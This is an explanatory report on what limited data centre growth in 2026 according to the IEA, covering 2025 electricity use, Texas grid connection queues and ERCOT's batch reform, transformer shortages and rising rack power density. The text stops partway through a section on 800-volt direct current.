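# What limits data centre growth: the bottlenecks identified by the International Energy Agency in 2026

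## What the IEA reported and what a data centre needs

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 32 member countries, gathers energy statistics and advises governments on energy policy. In April 2026 it reported that the world's data centres had used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, even though much of what companies need to build and power them had become harder to get.

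The agency reports shortages of grid connections, gas turbines, transformers (devices that raise or lower the voltage of electricity), advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip). It also reports that planning and regulatory offices are struggling with the number of applications, and that more communities are opposing data centres near them. Construction now costs more than the companies behind it can pay from their own funds, so it depends on outside investors and lenders, who can change their minds.

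### The April report and what came after it

The list comes from two documents that the IEA released on 16 April 2026: a report by Spencer, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, and a press release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The press release lists gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other IT components, and planning systems whose delays hold up grid connections. Only the report includes the memory shortage and the dependence on capital markets. The report also describes local opposition as an obstacle to building, while the press release describes it as public concern about prices and the environment.

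This special report belongs to the World Energy Outlook, the IEA's flagship series, and gives the views of the agency's staff, which member governments do not necessarily share. Spencer and colleagues thank outside reviewers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia, as well as from GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, and Hitachi Energy, which makes transformers. These reviewers know the delivery times at first hand, but several work for companies that gain or lose depending on how serious the shortages look. The passage on physical bottlenecks is only about two pages long and is part of a chapter on whether the IEA should adjust its forecast of electricity demand. The agency examined the shortages to judge how far they would hold consumption back.

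The IEA describes the 2026 report as a follow-up to *Energy and AI*, published in April 2025. Natalie Kauf of the IEA presented the findings at the Asia Clean Energy Forum on 11 June 2026. The slides, *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), show "almost 20%" in the text and 17% in the chart beside it, so the larger number is rounded up rather than revised.

No IEA publication with a confirmed date in October 2026 appears to restate or change the list of bottlenecks. The publication date of the IEA's *Powering Artificial Intelligence* is uncertain. The report was on the agency's website at some point between 14 October and 19 November 2026, because the menu on its page listed the Oil Market Report of 14 October and still showed the 2025 edition of the World Energy Outlook as the latest. It may have been published before 14 October.

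On Thursday 19 November 2026, Xinhua reported the release of the *World Energy Outlook 2026* in *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026). The report's main subject is the disruption of oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for Carbon Brief, found that the main scenarios had changed little since the 2025 edition despite that shock. On data centres, the agency again warned of strained grids, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Its figure for data centre demand in 2030, roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours, is close to the one it gave in April.

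### How much electricity data centres used in 2025

Power is the rate at which a data centre draws electricity at a given moment, measured in watts. Energy is the total it draws over a period, measured in watt-hours. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and drawing one gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Both matter because a grid must be able to meet a data centre's highest power draw on the worst day of the year, while annual statistics measure energy.

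The world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, some 1.5% of world supply, according to Space Daily's *The energy debate around AI keeps anchoring on the watt-hours* (2026). For 2025 the IEA gives 485 TWh. The growth follows directly:

485 − 415 = 70 TWh

70 ÷ 415 = 0.169, or about 17%

Dividing these totals by 8.76 gives average power. Data centres drew about 55 GW on average in 2025, 8 GW more than in 2024.

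World electricity demand grew by 3% in the same year to reach 28,600 TWh, a figure from the IEA's mid-year update cited in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. The increase was therefore about 830 TWh. Data centres made up 1.7% of the world's electricity use and roughly 8% of its growth. They remain a small consumer globally, but they grow fast, and each one adds a large load at a single site that the local grid has to handle.

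Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew much faster, by 50%. These centres have large numbers of servers built around accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the parallel calculations AI needs. Their growth started from a smaller base. If they had accounted for the whole 70 TWh increase, they would have used 140 TWh in 2024, about a third of the total. If use at other data centres grew at all, the AI-focused ones used less than that.

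This happened even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The major model providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier, and people have moved to tasks that use more energy. Generating video, or having a model reason at length or work as an agent, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

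All these totals are estimates, because few operators publish their consumption. The IEA acknowledged this gap in its 2025 study, in the chapter that REGlobal's *Energy for AI* reprints in part. The growth rate is less certain than the totals. An error of 3% in the 2025 figure alone, about 15 TWh, would change the rate by three and a half percentage points. Most of the error cancels out if the agency's method errs in the same direction every year, and it is mildly reassuring that the 17% growth rate agrees with the IEA's earlier projection. After any plausible correction, the rate would still be well above the 3% for the world as a whole.

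### One project from site to operation

In an invented example, a company wants to build a data centre with a peak draw of 100 megawatts (MW), a tenth of a gigawatt. At full load all year, it would use 0.876 TWh. Eighty such data centres would account for the growth in data centre electricity use in 2025.

The company first needs a site and permission to build on it. It looks for land near high-voltage lines and fibre-optic cables, then applies to the local authority, which considers issues such as land use, noise, water and the diesel generators that many centres keep for emergencies. Two of the obstacles arise at this stage, because the planning office may have a backlog of similar applications and residents may object, which can prolong the process or end it. Financing is another obstacle, since the company must pay for land and studies long before it has anything to sell, and lenders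 usually want evidence that the site can get power.

Usually at the same time, the company asks the grid operator for a connection and joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for one. The operator's engineers work out whether the existing lines and substations could carry another 100 MW when everyone else's demand is at its highest. If not, somebody has to build new lines or enlarge a substation before the data centre can open at full size. A company that does not want to wait can build its own power plant on the site. Most such plants burn gas, so a shortage of gas turbines affects these data centres. It also affects grid-connected projects, because the power companies that supply the grid are buying turbines from the same manufacturers.

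The third need is electrical equipment. Power reaches the site at a voltage far too high for computers, so transformers lower it in stages. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, cuts off any part that develops a fault. In an AI data centre, the servers' power draw can repeatedly swing by more than half of its rated level within a second, according to the IEA, and on-site batteries are becoming the usual way to smooth these swings. Late transformer deliveries can delay the project at two points, because the grid operator needs transformers for its substation and the developer needs them on the site.

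A data centre also needs servers and cooling. Technicians mount the servers in racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator. According to the IEA, by 2027 one advanced rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its cooling would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. Shortages of chips and memory limit the supply of servers. An accelerator cannot work without high-bandwidth memory, and the manufacturer must join the two in a late production stage called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these points can leave a company with few working servers to install, even if its building is finished and connected to the grid.

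Operators fill a new data centre with servers over time, and they often request a larger grid connection than they need at first. The 100 MW site may therefore draw only 30 or 40 MW for a while.

In practice these steps overlap. A developer with enough money will order transformers before it has its permit and reserve chips before the building is finished, accepting the risk that something else the site needs will be missing. The site still cannot run until everything is in place.

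### How use could surge while supplies tightened

The invented project also helps explain the oddest part of the IEA's findings. Suppose it opens in January and draws 40 MW on average in its first year, then 80 MW in its second as more servers go in. Its annual consumption doubles from 0.35 TWh to 0.70 TWh, yet nobody has to grant a permit, approve a connection or deliver a large transformer in that second year.

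Data centre growth in 2025 probably came largely from capacity that companies had ordered and connected before shortages worsened. A centre that used electricity that year already had its site, grid connection and transformers, and its developer had secured most of these in earlier years, when they were easier to get. Servers are a partial exception, because an operator can buy and install them fairly quickly in a building that is ready for them. This is an inference from the order in which the work happens, not from data on when companies contracted for that capacity.

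The timing of the shortages supports it. The IEA wrote in April 2026 that the memory shortage had developed over the previous six months, which puts its start around October 2025, too late to have had much effect on that year's electricity use. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, but an undelivered turbine neither powers a data centre nor adds to the consumption figures. Meanwhile, construction already under way continued quickly. The agency found from satellite images that the capacity of what it calls AI factories, advanced data centres designed specifically for AI, had more than tripled in 18 months.

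Many of the alarming numbers about data centres are for planned capacity, not operating capacity. Our 100 MW project counts as 100 MW in a list of proposals from the day the company announces it, although it uses no power until it opens and may never open. A developer can also apply in several places for a centre it intends to build only once. The IEA expects that some of the projects now in the pipeline will not go ahead. Nuclear power is an extreme example. According to the IEA, data centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from small modular reactor projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by April 2026. The later figure is four-fifths of the combined average draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

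Shortages mainly affect data centres between planning and operation, delaying projects and causing some to be dropped. A transformer that arrives a year late in 2026, for example, delays a building that would have opened in 2027 or 2028, along with its servers. Data centres' electricity consumption in 2025 was in line with the IEA's projections, so shortages had evidently not reduced it below the expected level. The agency thinks they make the fastest growth paths less likely over the next few years, but its central projection still has consumption roughly doubling by 2030.

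## Waiting for a grid connection

A company can build a data centre in one to two years, but in many jurisdictions it may wait five to ten years for a grid connection, according to the IEA. If it applied for power on the day building work began, the finished data centre would stand idle for three to nine years. Few developers would accept that, so they are more likely to apply first and build later, look for a place with spare capacity, or plan to generate power on site. The delay therefore mostly causes projects to start late or move elsewhere, and only occasionally leaves finished buildings empty.

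A year earlier, in *Energy and AI*, the agency had estimated that around 20% of planned data centre projects were at risk of delay. That estimate is now out of date because it covered the projects planned at the time, and the number of connection requests has grown greatly since then, at least in Texas.

### From application to energising

Texas is a good place to follow a connection request because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, publishes its procedure in detail. Until July 2026, ERCOT handled requests one at a time, under the rules in its *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025). The rules applied to "large loads", sites with a peak demand of at least 75 MW, so they would have covered the invented 100 MW data centre in the previous section.

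The developer applies to the utility that owns the nearby high-voltage lines, pays a fee, and submits its peak demand, the date it wants power and a schedule showing how its demand will rise to that peak. The utility notifies ERCOT, and engineers from both organisations meet to agree what the studies must cover.

The utility then runs the studies. In one, it checks whether the new demand would overload lines or transformers, both in normal operation and when an important piece of equipment has failed. In another, it simulates the seconds after a fault to see whether the grid would recover. In a third, it checks whether circuit breakers could still interrupt a short circuit. These studies matter for data centres because they may disconnect themselves abruptly when the voltage dips. In June 2026 ERCOT warned that four groups of large loads could together stop drawing more than 3.2 GW during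 a disturbance, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The grid would suddenly have that much surplus power, and its frequency would jump.

On paper, ERCOT's own review adds at most 40 working days, or eight weeks, to the wait. ERCOT has ten working days to comment on the preliminary report, can take twenty more, and then has ten for the final version. Even if questions go back and forth for longer, the review cannot account for a five-year wait. Most of the time must go into the utility's studies, repeating them, and building whatever they show is missing.

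If the existing grid cannot carry the full load, the utility and the developer rewrite the schedule around the date the upgrades should be ready, though the site may get part of its power before then. The developer signs an agreement, puts up financial security and tells the utility to start building. A short line to a nearby substation may be enough, but some projects need a new transmission line or a larger substation, which requires scarce transformers.

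A finished connection still needs permission to operate. Billo (2026) told ERCOT's board in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* that, since February 2026, every large load in Texas has had to pass a stability assessment five to eight months before it first takes power. Passing does not guarantee that a load can start operating. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott called for a halt to new data centre connections when 17 large loads, with a combined peak of about 6.6 GW, had cleared every step except the final approval to energise. Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026) gives ERCOT's account of the halt, which interrupted a larger reform described below.

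Power plants also need connection studies, and the same system handles them. In June 2026, ERCOT had about 452 GW of connection requests for generators and batteries, slightly more than it had from large consumers.

### How one project can undo another's studies

Each study depends on assumptions about which other projects will go ahead, and those assumptions are often wrong. Suppose the lines into an area can carry another 500 MW. Three developers apply, and the operator studies their applications in order.

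- Project A asks for 400 MW, which fits and leaves 100 MW.
- Project B asks for 300 MW. It needs an upgrade, which adds 500 MW and leaves 300 MW after B has taken its share.
- Project C asks for 200 MW, which fits as long as the upgrade for B goes ahead.

If B withdraws, nobody is left to pay for the upgrade, and C does not fit in the 100 MW that remains after A. The engineers have to study C again, and its developer may face an unplanned bill and delay. If A withdraws instead, B and C together need exactly the 500 MW that the lines can already carry. Both studies then include an upgrade that neither project needs, and redoing them could save years.

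In Texas, the more common problem was a project becoming firm while its neighbours were still being studied. Once a developer had finished its studies and made its commitments, ERCOT required neighbouring projects to include that load in their own studies, even half-finished ones. Many requests are for 1 GW or more, so adding or removing one can change the results for a whole area. In December 2025, ERCOT tightened the test for including a project, but with hundreds of requests arriving, another was nearly always about to pass it.

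### Why new lines take longer still

A data centre usually stands on one site under one local authority, but a transmission line may cross many local jurisdictions and the land of hundreds of owners, and a dispute over one short stretch can delay the whole line. Before construction, planners must show that the line is needed, regulators must approve it and its cost, and the utility must settle a route and acquire the land. In its 2025 study, the IEA estimated that the whole process takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A long wait for a connection is often largely a wait for a line, so these years should not be added to the five to ten for a connection.

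Texas moves fairly quickly by these standards, but much time still passes before building begins. In its 2024 transmission plan, ERCOT proposed a network of 765-kilovolt lines, a higher voltage than the state had used before. The state regulator approved the first three routes, into the oil-producing Permian Basin, in April 2025, and ERCOT's board endorsed the rest only in December. ERCOT's *2025 Report on Existing and Potential Electric System Constraints and Needs* (2025) counts 1,329 miles of these lines approved for construction, along with 1,585 miles at 345 kilovolts.

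Developers and utilities also each want the other to commit first. A data centre developer does not want to spend heavily until it knows that a line is coming. The utility does not want to build a line for a customer that may never arrive, since other customers could end up paying for it. The grid operator needs to know which requests are serious to plan properly, but the connection queue is a poor guide.

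### The queue in Texas

In December 2024 ERCOT's queue for large loads stood at 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The queue reached 130 GW four months later and over 230 GW by January 2026. The IEA compares these figures with the record peak demand for the whole ERCOT grid, about 85 GW. In the first quarter of 2026 ERCOT received 198 new requests, which took the total to about 410 GW, according to Billo. The new requests averaged roughly 0.9 GW each, as much as nine of our invented data centres.

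The most recent total, about 474 GW, comes from a letter Abbott sent to ERCOT in August 2026. Data centres account for about 90% of that total.

| Date | Large loads in the queue | Multiple of record peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 |
| April 2025 | 130 GW | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | over 230 GW | 2.7 |
| April 2026 | about 410 GW | 4.8 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | about 474 GW | 5.5 |

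The queue had grown to seven and a half times its original size in 20 months, though it shrank at times. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) records a slight fall in February and early March, after some developers cancelled projects.

Data Center Frontier breaks the queue down by stage, which is more informative than the total. Its breakdown comes from ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, in which the queue totalled 445.8 GW, a little above the figure presented to the board in June.

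| Stage | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Agreements signed and security paid | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Already energised | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The first row is not all speculative, since it includes projects whose utilities are still working on the studies. But more than 50 gigawatts had no completed study for every gigawatt that had started taking power since ERCOT began tracking large loads in 2022.

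### Why the queue measures neither demand nor the shortage

Some requests are duplicates. If a company applies in four places for one 500 MW data centre, the queue includes 2,000 MW of requests, and the company will withdraw three of them once it knows which site can get power soonest. Other requests are speculative. A landowner or small developer with no customer can apply in the hope of selling the site later, because land with a power connection is worth much more than land without one. Long waits encourage both kinds of request, since applying early and more than once makes sense when a connection takes years, and this makes the queue longer for everyone.

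Nobody has published a reliable count of speculative or duplicate requests in Texas, but experts cited by Utility Dive say such requests may make up a substantial portion of the queue. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, 465 TWh more than in 2025, which adds about 53 GW of average demand. Data centres in the Texas queue are requesting roughly 427 GW, eight times as much. The comparison is rough because the requests are for peak power, but even if the Texas projects drew only half of what they requested on average, they would need four times the growth that the IEA expects worldwide.

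The timing is just as implausible. Most applicants expect to be operating by 2030, according to ERCOT (2026), yet the Texas grid gained only about 23 GW of new generating capacity between 2024 and 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By mid-2026, official forecasts based on such requests implied that Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production within six years. ERCOT, which produces the forecasts, says they are wrong, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

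The shortage is still real. A grid can be short of capacity in one area and have plenty in the next, and a statewide total hides the difference. The queue also leaves out some real demand, from developers who gave up or decided to generate all their own power and from data centres below 75 MW. In April 2026 ERCOT knew of 157 medium-sized data centres and cryptocurrency sites, which together expect to need almost 8.8 GW.

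A better measure would be the capacity that serious projects need in a given place by a given year, minus what the grid there can supply. Even contracts give only a rough idea of this gap. AEP Texas, a utility, had contracts for 41 GW of additional demand through 2030, 88% of it for data centres. The 41 GW is nearly half of the whole grid's record peak demand. AEP warns that the dates depend on the resources available.

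### Deposits, readiness tests and deadlines

The simplest way to shorten a connection queue is to make applying expensive. A grid operator can ask for a large deposit, proof that the developer controls the land, and evidence of financing. A developer who files four applications for one data centre then has to pay four deposits. AEP Texas asks its customers for all three and also makes them disclose overlapping requests.

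A deposit can also stop serious developers who are short of money, though. A hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large data centres, could afford deposits on several sites before deciding which to use, while a smaller developer with one good project might not be able to afford any. The right amount is hard to set, particularly when a connected site is worth far more than the deposit.

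Under a rule of "first ready, first connected", the operator connects projects in the order they can start, and no longer by date of application. A developer with land, permits and money can overtake one that has been waiting longer with none of these. The weakness is that some of the evidence of readiness is circular, because lenders often want to see a power connection before they commit, and the operator wants to see the lenders' commitment before it offers a connection.

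Use-it-or-lose-it rules let the grid operator give a project's reserved capacity to someone else if the developer misses a milestone or never draws the power. But the operator has to decide what counts as use, which is hard when data centres fill up gradually. If our 100 MW site draws 40 MW in its first year, the developer may be hoarding the other 60 MW or waiting for servers. If a late transformer caused the delay, taking the connection away would punish the developer for a shortage it didn't cause.

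All these rules determine who gets the existing capacity, and they can free a good deal of it where dormant projects hold large reservations. They do not add new lines, however, so if the serious projects alone need more than the grid can carry, some will still have to wait.

### The Texas batch reform

In June 2026 the Texas regulator approved a more thorough change. ERCOT now studies large loads together in batches, the first of which is called Batch Zero. According to ERCOT (2026), no other independent grid operator in the United States had done this for large consumers. In the example of projects A, B and C, a single study of all three should avoid much of the repetition.

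Developers had until 10 July 2026 to submit their technical studies. ERCOT then sorts the projects into three groups. Those far enough along keep the capacity allotted to them in earlier studies. Others enter the joint study and may receive all of the capacity they requested, part of it, or none until a later batch. The rest must wait for a later batch.

Under the original timetable, ERCOT would tell each developer in spring 2027 how much power it could have. The developer would then have until about June to post financial security and prove control of its site, and ERCOT would publish the final transmission plan in the autumn. This order is sensible because few companies would commit much money before knowing how much power they would get. But some projects in the first round of results will drop out a few months later, so ERCOT will still have to redo some studies and adjust the plan, although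 batching reduces the number of restudies.

Political intervention then delayed the process. On 3 August 2026 Abbott called for a halt to new data centre connections until the state had answers about the projects' use of energy, water and public money. ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for sorting the applicants and issued provisional results on 3 September. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) states that a project can still lose its place if it fails verification. Developers and utilities must provide sworn statements for these checks, using the forms on ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page. ERCOT also planned to survey more than 400 data centres for the audit (Weber, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026), well beyond the roughly 300 in Batch Zero that are above the size threshold.

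ERCOT aimed to file the audit by 10 December 2026. In August it told the regulator that it would not finish the Batch Zero study by 9 April 2027 as planned, and it had not set a new date. The state's environmental regulators resumed reviewing data centre permits in November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026), but an environmental permit does not provide a grid connection. The reform therefore has no results to judge yet, though it has made it much clearer who is asking for power and has further delayed projects that were nearly ready.

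The state is also changing how it forecasts demand. After 2026, the official forecast will include a large load only if its developer has signed a connection agreement that meets the regulator's standards, according to ERCOT (2026). This should remove most speculative projects, but it could also make the forecast too low for later years, because a serious project planned for 2032 may not have an agreement to sign in 2027.

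### Connections that the operator can interrupt

Grid operators plan for the few hours when demand is highest, so the lines have spare capacity for most of the year. A non-firm connection lets a data centre use that capacity straight away, on condition that the operator may reduce its supply when the grid is under stress.

The potential is large. The IEA finds that if data centres were flexible in 0.1–1% of hours, the grid would have room for all the new data centre capacity it projects to 2035. Over a year, the range is:

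8,760 × 0.001 = 8.8 hours

8,760 × 0.01 = 88 hours

That is about one working day a year at the low end and a little over three and a half days at the high end. Some projects might still have to wait for a connection, because the finding applies only to the capacity in the agency's projection, which is far smaller than the total requested, and because a single overloaded line may be under stress for many more hours than the system as a whole.

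Batch Zero includes an option of this kind. A developer can start using part of the grid's capacity before the full upgrades are finished if it agrees to let ERCOT's control system automatically cut its consumption whenever the local lines reach their limits. Another option credits data centres for generating some of their own power, so that they need less from the grid.

When the grid supply drops, a data centre can switch to batteries or generators, or an AI company can pause a training run and resume it later. Answering users is harder to postpone, but a company with several data centres may be able to send that work to another site. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030. It recommends that grid operators offer data centres faster connections in return for this flexibility.

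The contracts are a bigger difficulty than the engineering. Many data centres belong to landlords who rent space to other companies. The landlord signs the grid agreement, but the tenants own the servers, and their leases may promise almost uninterrupted power. A promise of 99.99% availability, for example, allows about 53 minutes of interruption a year. Even nine hours would be about ten times that limit, unless the landlord had backup power for all of it.

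That backup costs money. Running a 100 MW site for four hours takes 400 megawatt-hours of storage, and in a heatwave the grid may be under stress for longer than that, or again the next day. Diesel generators can run for longer, but environmental permits often limit their hours. Companies that switch off their servers instead lose the use of very expensive chips. The direct loss from being offline for 1% of hours might be small compared with the gain from opening two years earlier. Lenders may still refuse to finance the site if the contract sets no firm limit on interruptions, because they have to plan for the worst year.

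Texas has not settled all of those terms. ERCOT is preparing separate rules for cutting off large loads when it expects a statewide power shortage, but the warning times and trigger points were still not final in June 2026, according to Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*. Developers cannot price interruptions until they know how often they may occur and how much notice they will get.

### Rule changes beyond Texas

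Most of the Texas grid lies outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission in most other states. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the commission to write standard rules for connecting large consumers. The commissioners have since approved orders unanimously, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Development*. Waiting times can't change until utilities and regional operators turn such orders into working procedures.

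Britain adopted a version of "first ready, first connected" in 2025, and its system operator reordered the queue that December. Power plants and batteries had to show that they were ready and fitted the government's energy plan. Data centres only had to show that they were ready, so the reform screened them less strictly. In early 2026 the regulator, Ofgem, began consulting on tougher rules for large consumers.

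The European Commission published a package on electricity grids in December 2025. It encourages member states to stop serving applicants strictly in order of arrival, and proposes faster permits for grid projects. The guidance leaves many decisions to national regulators, and the European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposed laws.

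## Transformers and other electrical equipment

A data centre with an approved grid connection still needs equipment such as transformers to receive power, and the utility may need similar equipment to supply it. The IEA says transformers take two to three years to arrive on average. The building takes only one to two years, so a developer who orders transformers when construction starts may finish the server halls before the equipment to power them arrives.

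### From the high-voltage line to the chip

Grids carry power over long distances at high voltage because this reduces the current, and with it the energy lost as heat in the wires. Chips run at about one volt, so equipment between the grid and the chip lowers the voltage in stages, by a factor of more than 100,000 in total.

Suppose the example 100 MW data centre draws power from a 138,000-volt line. A large transformer in the site's substation lowers the voltage to 34,500, and cables carry the power to smaller transformers beside the server halls, which lower the voltage to about 400. A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current (AC), which flows back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, passes through one coil and magnetises the core first one way and then the other. The changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other coil. If that coil has a quarter as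 many turns, its voltage is a quarter as high, as in the step from 138,000 to 34,500 volts.

Switchgear stands on both sides of each large transformer, so technicians can isolate one part of the site for repairs while the rest keeps running.

When the grid fails, batteries respond almost at once and carry the load for a few minutes while the diesel generators start. In many data centres, all the power passes through this backup equipment even when the grid is working. A rectifier turns the AC into direct current (DC), which flows in only one direction and can charge a battery, and an inverter turns it back into AC to supply the racks. The racks have their own rectifiers because chips run on DC. Power electronics, semiconductor switches that open and close many thousands of times a second, then lower the voltage to the level the chip needs.

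A data centre's electrical equipment has to be large enough to power cooling, storage and networking as well as the servers. Servers account for around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity demand, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and those other uses account for most of the rest.

Large transformers are scarce and have the best-documented waits, but the whole electrical equipment supply chain is under pressure. In 2025 the IEA already reported higher demand for both low-voltage and high-voltage equipment. In April 2026 it added that factories could make only limited quantities of an important type of power electronics based on silicon carbide.

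### How long buyers wait

The average wait for a large power transformer is 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, according to a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 weeks. The IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports an industry survey that found waits of up to four years for large power transformers, twice as long as in 2021. Analysts at the consultancy PwC gave the same upper limit in May 2026, according to *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, an opinion piece by a company president (Dunlop, 2026).

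*JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that waits for transformers in the United States have quadrupled in four years, from about six months to more than two years. The rise is steeper than the IEA survey found, probably because the survey covered only large units, which already took about two years in 2021. Several figures circulating in late 2026 come from earlier surveys, so it is hard to tell whether waits have changed since the IEA's April report.

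If the developer of the 100 MW site orders a large transformer in December 2026 and waits the average 128 weeks, it will arrive in May 2029. A building begun on the same day would have been ready six to eighteen months earlier. Global Data Center Hub finds that developers are ordering sooner to avoid such delays, often years ahead, before they have signed a customer or made a final decision to build. Ordering this early ties up money in a transformer built for one site's voltage and capacity, and it may be hard to use elsewhere if the project fails.

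The wait for transformers can overlap with the wait for a grid connection. A developer facing five years in the connection queue has time to order transformers, provided it is confident enough of getting the connection to pay for them. Transformers are more likely to delay a project where the grid has spare capacity.

Utilities and data centre developers are also bidding against each other. Yury Dvorkin, who studies power grids at Johns Hopkins University, expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium. He told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that when a utility has to outbid a developer, its customers pay the extra cost through their electricity bills. If the utility is outbid, it may lack a transformer for the substation that another data centre is waiting for.

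### Why factories are slow to catch up

US demand for the transformers that connect power plants nearly quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, and demand for substation transformers more than doubled, according to Wood Mackenzie figures that Dunlop cites. Data centres are only partly responsible, because wind and solar farms also need transformers and utilities are replacing old ones. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* notes that many large transformers in service have outlived their intended lifespans. The IEA found that power transformer prices had risen by around 75% since 2019, after inflation.

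Manufacturers would normally respond to such prices by producing more, but transformer cores need grain-oriented steel, which is rolled and heated so that its crystals line up with the direction of the core's magnetism. That magnetism reverses 100 or 120 times a second, and in ordinary steel each reversal would waste a lot of energy as heat. Only one mill in the United States makes grain-oriented steel, according to Tuddenham. A US transformer manufacturer that needs more must either persuade that mill to expand or import the steel and pay the tariff.

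Tariffs also apply to finished transformers, and imports make up most of the US supply. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Gordon (2026) argues for lower tariffs on transformer metals and components, tax credits for US factories, and government support for a second domestic source of transformer steel.

Skilled workers still do much of the work on a large transformer by hand, such as winding and insulating the coils. A company that builds a new factory has to train these workers before the factory can run at full output. The IEA describes a severe worldwide shortage of skilled labour, including the engineers and technicians who install the equipment on site.

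Custom designs slow supply further. Each utility orders transformers to its own specifications, so long production runs are difficult and manufacturers can build little in advance without risk. One utility's spare may also not fit another's substation. Gordon therefore doubts that a government stockpile would help much, and would prefer that utilities and manufacturers simplify their designs.

Manufacturers also risk building too much capacity. Dvorkin and his doctoral student Boyu Yao modelled US supplies of grid equipment in a study published in November 2026, which Tuddenham describes. If demand stays high, the country will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years, and 30% short of other critical grid equipment. Data centres could account for as much as two-thirds of the shortfall. If demand grows only modestly, there will be enough transformers, but other equipment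 will still be about 16% short. A company that builds a transformer factory to meet high demand could therefore have idle machines if growth is modest. Connection queues are a poor guide to which case is more likely because speculative requests inflate them.

Some manufacturers are expanding anyway. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy plans a $528 million transformer factory in Gallman, Mississippi, more than twice the size of its existing plant nearby. Construction was due to begin in late 2026 and production in 2029. The factory will make transformers rated at 10 to 160 megavolt-amperes. This rating roughly equals the megawatts a transformer can carry, so one of the largest could supply the whole 100 MW site. However, the transformers will work at up to 230 kilovolts, which is too low for the main units on the new 345- and 765-kilovolt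 lines in Texas.

A buyer who needs a transformer before 2029 will have to get it from a factory that is already running or closer to completion than Gallman. Gordon expects the US shortage to last through 2030. In the meantime, utilities could make better use of the transformers they have. The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest installing cheap sensors that show each one's load in real time and recycling the metal from retired units.

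### What denser racks change

For the electrical equipment inside the building, the problem is the rising power draw of each rack. In 2020 a rack of Nvidia's Ampere chips drew around 13 kilowatts (kW), according to the IEA. A rack of Blackwell chips, the current generation when the agency published its report in April 2026, draws 130 kW. The agency puts a rack of Rubin chips, the next generation, at 600 kW and expects racks of one megawatt to follow.

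Manufacturers have made each chip more powerful and put more chips in each rack, so that they can exchange data quickly and work as a single computer. An Ampere rack held 32 chips of 400 watts each, or 12.8 kW in all. A Blackwell rack uses 130 kW, of which 72 kW goes to its 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and 58 kW to ordinary processors, networking and storage. The Ampere figure is supposed to include this other equipment too but leaves almost nothing for it, so the true increase in power per rack was probably somewhat less than tenfold.

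If the hypothetical 100 MW site uses 60 MW for its racks, it can run about 4,600 racks at 13 kW each, or 100 racks at 600 kW each. Either way, the site draws the same power from the grid, and its substation needs much the same transformers. Denser racks mainly complicate the final stage of power delivery, where cables, rectifiers and power electronics have to supply 600 kW to a space of less than one square metre. The IEA warns that with conventional designs, the power equipment for such racks would take up as much of the building as the computers.

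### The move to 800-volt direct current

One way to shrink this equipment is to raise the voltage. Electrical power (P) is voltage (V) multiplied by current (I):

P = V × I

A 600 kW rack supplied with direct current would need:

600,000 ÷ 400 = 1,500 amperes at 400 volts

600,000 ÷ 800 = 750 amperes at 800 volts

Doubling the voltage therefore halves the current. The power that a cable wastes as heat depends on the square of the current and on the cable's resistance (R):

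Loss = I² × R

In the same cable, half the current would cause a quarter of the loss. A designer who is content with the original loss can instead use a cable with four times the resistance:

750² × 4R = 1,500² × R

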